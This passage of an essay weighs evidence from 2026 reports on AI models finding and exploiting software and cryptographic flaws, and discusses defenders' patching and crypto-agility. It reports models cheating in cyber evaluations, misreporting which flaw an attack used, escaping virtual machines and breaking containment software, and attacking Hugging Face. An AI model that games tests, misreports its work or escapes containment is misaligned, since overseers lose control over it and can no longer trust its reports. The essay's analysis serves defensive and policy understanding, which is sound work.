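There is some evidence that AI systems search for flaws differently from older automated tools. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had probably used AI to find and exploit a flaw in a web-based administration tool. A programmer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's own login rules, so anyone with a valid password could skip the second login check. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the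 flaw before the criminals could use it widely. According to ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days*, Google's researchers said that older automated tools mostly look for crashes, whereas language models can infer what a programmer intended and notice code that contradicts it. They said the models still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large companies.

The same skill may work outside software. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that the abilities that help models analyse programs almost certainly apply to similar systems of rules, such as the tax code.

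But contradictory login rules are an old kind of flaw, even if a new kind of search found this one. Language models also learn about security from what people have written, so they may mostly look where people have already looked. If so, the Good–Turing estimate would work about as well for them as for human researchers.

### Has an AI found a new attack class?

As of early December 2026, no public report credits an AI with discovering a new attack class. The best-known software flaws that AI systems have found belong to old classes. *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) describes a critical flaw in Java that the security company Calif found with an OpenAI model in an hour, for less than $200 in usage fees. The flaw was a case of memory corruption, the oldest class in the table. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers,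 Exploits Zero-Days* describes a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that relies on integer overflow, in which a number is too large for its storage space and wraps around to a wrong value. Programmers have known about this problem for decades. Anthropic attributes the flaws Mythos found in several major cryptographic libraries to incorrect implementation.

The mathematical attacks are harder to classify. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) describes the symmetry in HAWK as previously unknown, but researchers had foreseen this kind of attack. The AES attack is only a faster version of an existing one. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) called the AES result "totally not a surprise" and suggested that Mythos's failure to find anything stronger might matter more.

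The quantum algorithm for structured lattices is the best published candidate for a new kind of attack. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) quotes one independent reviewer as saying that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise". But cryptographers have always known that somebody might find a faster algorithm for these problems. The result doesn't fit the second premise, because it challenged an assumption that experts knew they were making.

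Some relevant discoveries may also be unpublished. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption. Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*, which carries the statement in Greek, makes clear that these are the discoveries the US government referred to on 2 December. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell how new the attacks are. They said the public faced no immediate threat, but according to WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*, both plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

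Researchers have tested AI less on side channels, which include several of the classes in the table. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically studied whether language models could discover side channels. *uGen* (2026) found that models made recurring mistakes when writing known attacks on processors, and introduced a system that supplies the knowledge they lack.

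AI systems have not yet found a new class of attack, but that is only weak evidence that they can't. People published the nine classes over 50 years, or about one every five or six years. If AI systems found new classes at the same rate, they would have an 84% chance of finding none in their first year of serious searching. At ten times that rate, the chance would be about 17%, so finding none is mild evidence against a tenfold speed-up. However, people may take years to recognize that a strange new attack is the first of its kind.

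Ruthenis has since given a reason to expect current AI to find few new classes of attack. He thinks present training methods can produce "unboundedly superhuman hacking", because a computer can easily check whether an attack worked. But he calls all the mathematics AI has produced so far "conceptually stale", meaning it combines known pieces in known ways, however laboriously. Such an AI might find nearly every example of the known attack classes without discovering a new class.

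One reply in the same discussion was that language models have absorbed almost every concept that people have worked out. The cold-boot attack combined known ideas. If most undiscovered kinds of attack also combine known ideas, an attacker with that knowledge could find them without inventing new concepts.

### Does the argument apply to a particular system?

One of defenders' replies to the unknown-unknowns argument is that no new attack class has ever refuted a theorem whose assumptions held. This is true by definition, but it is useful because it means any new attack must break an assumption on a known list. For example, none of the nine classes helps an attacker who sees only a message encrypted with a one-time pad.

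But one item on the list can cover a lot. For example, seL4's assumption about hardware includes many physical facts about the chip. Rowhammer made that assumption false in a way that the people who first wrote it could hardly have foreseen. The reply also depends on the proof being correct, and Aumasson expects language models to find errors in published security proofs.

Another reply is that every attack needs some contact with its target, such as a message, a shared processor or a signal that escapes from the room. Removing a form of contact can therefore block attacks that nobody has discovered. A computer that ran no outsiders' programs was protected from the usual speculative-execution attacks for the 23 years before anyone published one. But people can overlook a form of contact, as the phone's owner would have overlooked the light on the speakers.

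Critics can also object that the argument applies equally to every system, so it predicts nothing about any particular one. Because it doesn't depend on how a system works, it would also imply that someone can beat a perfect tic-tac-toe player. Supporters could answer that general rates are still informative, just as an insurer can predict that some houses in a city will burn down without knowing which. In the same way, the history of attack classes is good evidence that many complicated systems have weaknesses of unknown kinds, but much weaker evidence about one simple system.

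We can test this by counting how many of the nine classes would have worked against the company's signing server. Suppose that its software is fully verified, that it runs no outsiders' programs, and that the attacker can only exchange messages with it. It has no database or language model and doesn't decrypt anything, so SQL injection, prompt injection and padding oracles wouldn't work. The proofs rule out memory corruption, which is how return-oriented programming normally starts. Cold-boot attacks need physical access, and Rowhammer usually needs a program running on the machine. That leaves timing analysis and the network version of Spectre, which is slow.

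Two out of nine is a low share, but either of the two could be enough to steal the key. If each undiscovered class had an independent two-in-nine chance of working on the server, finding three would give the attacker a 53% chance that at least one worked, and finding ten would give a 92% chance. The result depends heavily on how many classes remain, which nobody knows.

The company could do better by sending every reply exactly one second after the request arrived. That would stop both of the remaining attacks, which rely on timing the replies, and any undiscovered attack that needed the same information. But even if the nine attack classes were a random sample of all classes, zero successes out of nine would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 28% of undiscovered classes working on the server. And the company would be adding the delay because it already knew about timing attacks,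 whereas an engineer in 1990 would have had little reason to think of it.

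## What have AI attackers achieved against hardened targets so far?

Attackers rarely need a new kind of attack, because most software still has familiar kinds of flaws. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of these flaws, some in the world's most heavily tested programs, and turned many into working attacks. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that make the AI. They use the word "hardened" loosely, so it matters which defences each target had.

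### Ordinary software and undefended networks

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, ran Anthropic's model against about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program takes in data. They graded the worst crash it could cause from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, never got past level 3, but Mythos reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. The success rate was low, but a real attacker could try each program many times.

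The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built two simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Taking over the first, a company network called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a person. The second, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial equipment. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* with newer ones from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

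| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished (16 steps on average) | Never finished |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Never finished |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Finished 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | Never finished |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 6 of 10 | Finished 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

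Neither network had active defenders or defensive software. The models started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. It later said it was adding active defences, but its list of publications on 25 November included no results from a network that had them.

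Defenders could greatly reduce the chance that such a long attack succeeds. Suppose they have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps. The attacker would get through all of them undetected only 19% of the time, so a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. But an attacker who attacked ten such companies would still have about a 71% chance of taking over at least one.

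Some evidence suggests that AI systems are improving more slowly at hiding than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model, which OpenAI released in September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59% on long attack scenarios, but only from 51% to 52% on tasks that tested evasion.

AISI also reported in July that it found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A real attacker is free to cheat, but a shortcut that exploits a test's setup may not exist on a real network.

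### Browsers, kernels and cryptographic libraries

Browsers and operating systems are much harder targets, because experts and automated tools have searched them for vulnerabilities for decades. The table shows some of the most serious results that Anthropic and OpenAI reported. A browser runs code from web pages in a restricted area called a sandbox, so that a malicious page can't reach the rest of the computer.

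| Model | Target | What the attack could do | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | OpenBSD | Crash a machine over the network | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs |
| Mythos Preview (April) | FreeBSD | Take over a file server from the internet | Several hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | An unnamed browser | Run code outside the sandbox | 41 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | An unnamed operating-system kernel | Give an ordinary user full control | Under 12 hours |
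| Unreleased Claude model (October) | Chrome on a Mac | Start a program when the user opens a web page | Part of a few months' work |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November) | Linux kernel | Give an ordinary user full control, through 948 different flaws | $1.2 million |

Mythos found the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws without help after the initial instruction. OpenBSD is known for its security, and the most serious flaw Mythos found there in a thousand runs only lets an attacker crash machines. The FreeBSD flaw was worse and had been there for 17 years. FreeBSD has protections that would normally stop an attacker from exploiting such a flaw, but they happened not to cover that part of the code.

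Linux resisted better at first. Mythos found flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but it couldn't turn any of them into a working attack, even after several thousand scans. It succeeded only when it started as an ordinary user on the machine, and then it often had to combine two to four flaws. For example, it might use one flaw to locate the kernel's data and another to change it.

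This limit seems to have lasted about six months. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks by an unreleased model, including one that remotely runs code on a Linux machine without any action by the user.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that defences which make an attack tedious rather than impossible may become much weaker, because a model can do the tedious steps quickly. The security worker in the LessWrong discussion made the same prediction. In one test, Mythos combined a known Linux flaw with others to build an attack that gave it full control, in under a day and for less than $2,000.

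Carlini and colleagues claimed to have found thousands of other serious flaws, but outsiders could check very few of them in April, when software makers had fixed less than 1%. Anthropic published hashes of some of its secret reports so it could later prove it had written them. It also paid security contractors to review 198 reports, and they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of them. This is good evidence that most of the claimed flaws are real, although Anthropic sent the contractors the ones that looked most serious, so the other claims may be less reliable.

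Mythos found programming mistakes in how widely used cryptographic libraries implement TLS, SSH and a common way of using AES. Some of these mistakes would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages.

### Astra and the meaning of "hardened"

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a widely used browser and a widely used operating-system kernel. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts set the goal and supervised the work but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Up to 64 copies of the model worked together. They broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realized that the browser version they had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

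OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that Astra is the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity ability. A model can qualify by finding unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's tests covered only two targets, a browser and a kernel, and it didn't name either, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

Astra did less well in Irregular's tests. It solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven challenges in the hardest category. Seven failures are too few to show that such targets are safe, because a success rate of up to 35% would still be consistent with them at 95% confidence.

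Both accounts could be right, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and Irregular may have given the model less time. OpenAI's browser had its sandbox on, but in one of Irregular's tests, Astra took over part of a browser with its sandbox off. That attack wouldn't have been enough against a normal installation.

Anthropic's October results make OpenAI's claim more believable because Google acknowledged the flaws in its browser. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google gave official tracking numbers to 62 Chrome flaws and fixed them. Thirteen of the flaws let an attacker escape the sandbox. Another of the five attacks let someone with a stolen, locked Android phone copy its photos.

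Scores on collections of old flaws are weaker evidence. Astra got full marks on one such test, but OpenAI warned that its training data might have included information about the flaws. In one case, it couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different one it recalled. On 20 flaws that became public after its training, it still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

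### The search of the Linux kernel

The largest published search took place in October. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run of an automated system found 948 flaws in Linux that would let an ordinary user take full control, and that the system wrote a patch for each. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* identifies the model used as GPT-6 Cyber. It also reports that the model found 81 serious flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla has since fixed.

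Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the steps:

1. One group of AI agents picked out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security, about 7% of the code.
2. A second group searched those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. A third group tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine, and succeeded with 1,724 of them in 30 hours.
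4. Other agents turned the most promising flaws into 1,169 working attacks, against machines with the usual protections switched on. Some attacks used the same flaw, which left 948 separate flaws.

The run cost about $1,280 per flaw, and people still had to check the results. In an earlier run, the agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different unknown flaw from the one the agent was supposed to exploit. These cases show that a model's description of its own attack can be wrong even when the attack works.

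Ten days after the start, Linux's developers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main version of the kernel. Even if only those 61 were real, each would have cost about $20,000 to find, which many criminal groups could afford. The agents also used ten attack methods that were new to the outside experts OpenAI consulted. OpenAI is keeping the details secret, so others can't yet judge whether any of the methods is a new class of attack or just a new way to exploit a familiar kind of flaw.

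An attacker can use these 948 flaws only after getting a program onto the machine or taking over one that is already there. If the company's signing server ran Linux, an attacker couldn't use them to break in from the network. But an attacker who had taken over the file reader could use any unpatched flaw among them to reach the signing key.

### Software built to contain programs

AI systems have had mixed results against software designed mainly to contain other programs. OpenAI tested Astra on 22 programs similar to those it uses to restrict its own systems. Astra broke 10 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI also puts stronger barriers around the programs it uses.

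Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports that in an August test an OpenAI model escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times, but not from Firecracker, a minimal system designed for security. Mythos found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, written in a language designed to prevent memory corruption. The flaw was in a section where programmers had switched that protection off to work directly with memory. Carlini and colleagues report that the flaw would let a malicious virtual machine write to the host's memory, but Mythos couldn't turn it into a working escape.

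During 2026, models under test also reached real organizations. In the most famous case, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July (Schneier, *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*). OpenAI later said the incident had revealed vulnerabilities in its controls, which suggests software flaws or bad settings rather than a failure of verified or physical isolation.

### AES, verified kernels and air gaps

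In these reports, Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI, Irregular and Trail of Bits don't claim to have broken full AES, a verified kernel whose assumptions held, or a true air gap without physical access. These barriers may be as strong as their designers hoped, or hardly anyone may have seriously used AI to attack them.

AES is the strongest evidence for the optimistic reading. According to Anthropic, Mythos spent roughly $100,000 and wrote about a billion tokens (short pieces of text) working on AES, but only improved an attack on a shortened version of the cipher. At GPT-6 Cyber's prices, the same money would have paid for 78 ways to take over a Linux machine. The undisclosed discoveries could change this, but the companies' faster move to quantum-resistant encryption suggests that they affect public-key schemes rather than AES.

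The evidence about verified kernels is more mixed. GPT-6 Cyber searched seven percent of Linux, about 2.8 million lines, and found one usable flaw per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a kernel the size of seL4 would have about three usable flaws. None have been reported in seL4's verified code, but Anthropic's audit of seL4 was only a weak test of that code.

AI companies have also mostly looked for the kind of flaw that a proof like seL4's rules out. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory corruption, partly because a tool can confirm such flaws automatically and partly because their team knew them well. An attacker facing seL4 would have to look for a mistake in the specification, a bad setting or a leak through the hardware. Mythos has shown some of the necessary skill, since it also found login systems that let in people the programmers meant to keep out. But a test that counts memory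 errors is a poor measure of how well a model would do against a verified system.

Air gaps are the least tested of the three. AISI's models started with access to the network, so they never had to cross a gap. A realistic test would require deceiving employees or tampering with a supplier's products, which no responsible laboratory would do to a real company without its consent. Companies also have more reason to search Linux and Chrome for vulnerabilities than to test air gaps, because billions of people benefit from the fixes.

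Someone could test a verified kernel much more thoroughly for about the price of the Linux search. Spending $1.2 million on 10,000 lines would be about $120 a line, nearly 300 times what OpenAI spent per line on Linux. The testers could give the model control of one program on a machine running a fully verified version of seL4, and ask it to read another program's secret. If the model failed, that would be far better evidence of the kernel's security than the present lack of reports, particularly if the testers published everything it had tried.

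## Can defenders run out of flaws to fix?

A finished program contains a finite number of flaws. Each one that defenders repair leaves one fewer for attackers to use, so defenders who keep searching should eventually run out of flaws to fix. If so, AI tools that find flaws would help defenders more than attackers in the long run, even though both can use them.

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, went further in *flexHEG*, a talk mostly about tamper-resistant chips for AI. He claimed that in software "the defender just wins" when both sides are as capable as possible. He relied on proofs, which can rule out whole classes of flaws at once. He cited the helicopter programme that used seL4 and said the idea that software could be unhackable wasn't very controversial among people who had looked into it. A lot of work remained, such as writing and verifying drivers so that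 Nvidia's processors could run under seL4. He left out physical attacks and tampering by suppliers.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reached a similar conclusion from searching alone, writing that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported in April 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 flaws, all fixed in Firefox 150. In the past, an attacker could spend months of expert work finding one flaw that defenders' automated tools had missed. Mozilla expected this advantage to disappear because Mythos could find every kind of flaw that people could. Mythos had also found nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

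### What the argument needs

The argument depends on four conditions:

- Defenders have tools at least as good as the attackers'.
- Defenders get to use each new tool first.
- Repairs and new features don't add flaws as fast as defenders remove them.
- Users install the repairs.

Mozilla met the first two because it had early access to Mythos from Anthropic and over a hundred people to write and review the fixes. A volunteer who maintains a compression tool alone, as xz's maintainer did, may have neither.

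The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. A 2017 study of thousands of security fixes in open-source projects reported that 7% didn't fully remove the flaw and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. New features add flaws too. Suppose a program gains 10 flaws a month and its developers fix a fifth of the existing flaws each month. The total settles at 50, because the developers then fix 10 flaws a month, as many as they add. If AI helps them fix two fifths each month but also helps them write so much code that they add 30 flaws a month, the total rises to 75. Mozilla itself warned that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and that flaws might then multiply faster than anyone could find them.

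Developers can avoid some of this by changing the design so that a whole kind of attack stops working. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering shared templates that the browser's privileged code relied on. Mozilla made those templates unchangeable instead of fixing each case. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the AI models later tried this attack many times and failed.

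### Are the finds slowing down?

An early study found little sign that flaws were running out. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* analysed 1,391 flaws from a public database and found no clear decline in the rate of discovery for any of the four operating systems it examined separately, which included Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0. Even without correcting for biases that exaggerated any decline, Rescorla found that it took roughly three years to find half the flaws in a program. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, concluded from his analysis that the supply of security bugs seemed "practically inexhaustible".

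*Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, found that reports of old flaws in OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority, became less frequent over time. The study traced each flaw to the version that introduced it and counted reports of those already present in May 1998. People reported 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study and 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that people had found about 68% of the original flaws by the end, which would leave about 40.

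In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable, but newer code wasn't necessarily safer than older code.

These studies counted reported flaws but couldn't measure how hard people were looking. A decline in reports could mean that few flaws were left, or that the remaining ones were too hard for people to find. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos found in 2026 was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but nobody had reported it.

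Firefox shows what happens when the tools suddenly improve:

| Period | Security flaws fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 20–30 a month |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| July 2026 (Firefox 153 only) | 60, plus three bundles |
| August 2026 (Firefox 154 only) | 54, plus four bundles |

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws in its April announcement as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. But it didn't test whether each one could be used in an attack, and an attacker would normally have to combine several to take over a computer.

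The table doesn't show whether the total has fallen since April, because Mozilla groups most of the flaws its own staff find into bundles of unstated size. Three bundles in Firefox 150 contained 316 flaws. The individually listed flaws come mostly from outside researchers, who reported 41 in all of April. Mozilla (2026) listed 60 for one release in July and 54 for the next in August. Outsiders were still finding flaws after Mozilla's big search, and GPT-6 Cyber later found dozens more. Firefox had not run out of flaws in 2026, but the number remaining may have fallen, because better tools and more searchers could have kept discoveries high.

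Comparing independent searches would be more informative about how many flaws remain than counting reports. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 20 in common. The second search found a fifth of the first search's flaws. If it also found about a fifth of all the flaws, its 80 finds suggest a total of about 400. The two searches together found 160, leaving about 240. This estimate would be too low if both searches used similar models that found the same easy flaws.

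### Why small programs are easier to defend

A defender can be fairly safe without fixing every flaw, but the fraction they need to fix depends on how many flaws there were. Suppose an attacker finds each flaw with probability 0.5 and the defender has already fixed each with probability 0.95. The chance that a given flaw is both known to the attacker and unfixed is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. With n independent flaws, the attacker has at least one usable flaw with probability 1 − 0.975^n.

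| Original flaws | Chance that this attacker has a usable flaw | Chance for an attacker who finds every flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 23% |
| 20 | 40% | 64% |
| 100 | 92% | 99.4% |

The last column shows the most a superhuman attacker could gain. Even an attacker who finds every flaw fails 77% of the time against a program that started with five flaws, because the defender has usually fixed them all. In a program with 100 flaws, the defender would have to fix about 99.7% of them to reduce the first attacker's chance of success to 12%.

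Freedom to Tinker suggested as a rule of thumb that commercial software has about one serious security bug per 3,000 lines, which happens to match the rate at which GPT-6 Cyber found usable flaws in Linux. At that rate, 15,000 lines of code, slightly more than seL4 has, would contain about five flaws, and 300,000 lines, less than 1% of Linux, would contain about 100. This is a strong reason to keep the trusted computing base small, even without a proof that it is correct.

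The calculation assumes that the flaws the attacker finds are independent of the ones the defender has fixed. Rescorla thought this was roughly true of human researchers, because they tend to examine different parts of a program. But if the attacker uses the same AI model as the defender, it may find only flaws that the defender has already fixed, so its chance of finding a remaining flaw could be close to zero. A newer model may be especially good at finding flaws the older one missed. If five of the 100 flaws remain and the attacker's newer model finds each with probability 0.9, the attacker will almost certainly find at least one. It therefore matters a lot which side gets a new model first.

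### How long do patches take to spread?

In Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Bruce Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can get patches to users quickly. Browsers largely manage this by updating themselves, but many other systems get patches more slowly. In 2017 the malicious program WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier. Verizon's 2024 breach report estimated that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws that appeared on a US government list of flaws attackers were known to use.

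Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos turned a known Linux flaw into a working attack in under a day. If organizations install a patch at a steady rate and half of all machines have it after 55 days, only about 1% have it after one day.

Rescorla therefore questioned whether defenders should look for flaws at all. In his model, publishing a flaw along with its fix reduces the expected damage only if p(S + D) > D. Here p is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, S is the damage they would do while it was secret, and D is the damage they do to unpatched machines after publication. If S is half of D, publication reduces the expected damage only if p is above two thirds. If automatic updates then cut D to a quarter, p only has to be above one third.

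AI probably raises p, since attackers can run similar models on the same code, but it may also raise D by helping attackers turn patches into attacks faster. Rescorla's advice to search less makes little sense for a browser that updates itself within days, though it still makes some sense for factory equipment that nobody updates for years.

### Replacing a broken cipher

Cryptographic algorithms take much longer to replace than ordinary software. In a 2024 draft plan, NIST said that going from a new standard to full use has historically taken 10 to 20 years. The table shows how long NIST allowed, or plans to allow, people to keep using an old algorithm after publishing a standard for its replacement. Triple DES, which applies DES three times, was a stopgap after DES became too weak.

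| Old algorithm | Replacement | Standard published | Deadline for stopping | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple DES | AES | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |
| SHA-1 | SHA-2 | 2002 | 2030 | 28 |
| RSA and elliptic curves | ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | 2024 | 2035 in the 2024 draft | 11 |

NIST promised to bring the last deadline forward after the December warnings. Replacement is slow because two computers can use a new algorithm only if both support it, so nobody can switch off the old one until nearly everyone has upgraded. Data encrypted with the old algorithm also has to stay secret after the switch. If a hospital takes 10 years to replace an algorithm and its records must remain private for 20, the old algorithm has to resist attack for 30 years.

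Hardware flaws take the longest to fix. Many devices have a public key burned into permanent memory and refuse to start any software that lacks a matching signature. Neither an attacker nor the owner can replace that key. If someone breaks the signature scheme, every such device will accept the attacker's software until its owner throws it away, which may take 15 years or more for a car or an industrial controller. Davidad therefore recommends that new chips include circuits for quantum-resistant cryptography, which owners might need within the hardware's lifetime.

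### Crypto-agility

Estonia benefited from crypto-agility when researchers found the flaw in its identity cards' RSA keys. The chips also supported elliptic curves, so cardholders could switch over the internet without getting new cards.

But supporting several algorithms can also create a weakness. In the 1990s, US export rules required some products to use deliberately weak keys. Many servers still supported those keys in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker in the middle of a connection could trick both sides into using them. So a system that can switch to a new algorithm must also be able to refuse the old one.

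The update mechanism needs protection too. If customers check the company's updates with P-256 and an attacker breaks that curve, the attacker can sign a false update as easily as the company can sign an update that replaces the curve. The company could install a second public key on customers' machines beforehand, for a hash-based signature scheme such as SLH-DSA. It would keep the matching secret key offline and use it only to authorize the replacement.

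### Two locks instead of one

A hybrid scheme keeps working while defenders replace an algorithm that has failed. To encrypt a connection, two computers might agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then hash the two together to make the key. An attacker who learns only one secret can't compute the key. Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of SIKE and an elliptic curve in 2019. When mathematicians broke SIKE three years later, the elliptic curve still protected any traffic recorded during the test.

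If each algorithm had an independent 10% chance of failing within a decade, the chance of both failing would be 1%. Even as a rough estimate, this requires the algorithms to rely on different mathematics, since one discovery could break two lattice schemes together. A large quantum computer would certainly break the elliptic curve algorithm, leaving only ML-KEM to protect the connection. A faulty random number generator could expose both secrets even if neither algorithm was broken.

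An attacker who has recorded an encrypted connection can break one of the two algorithms this year, wait ten years for a way to break the other, and then read the data. To forge a signature, the attacker must break both algorithms while customers' machines still accept the pair.

Hybrids add little data to encryption, where ML-KEM typically adds about a kilobyte in each direction at the start of a connection. The increase is more noticeable for signatures, because a P-256 signature takes 64 bytes and the smallest ML-DSA signature adds 2,420. That is trivial for a software update but not for a sensor that sends a few bytes at a time. The company's customers would also have to require both signatures. If older machines accept either one so that they keep working during the changeover, an attacker needs to break only the weaker scheme.
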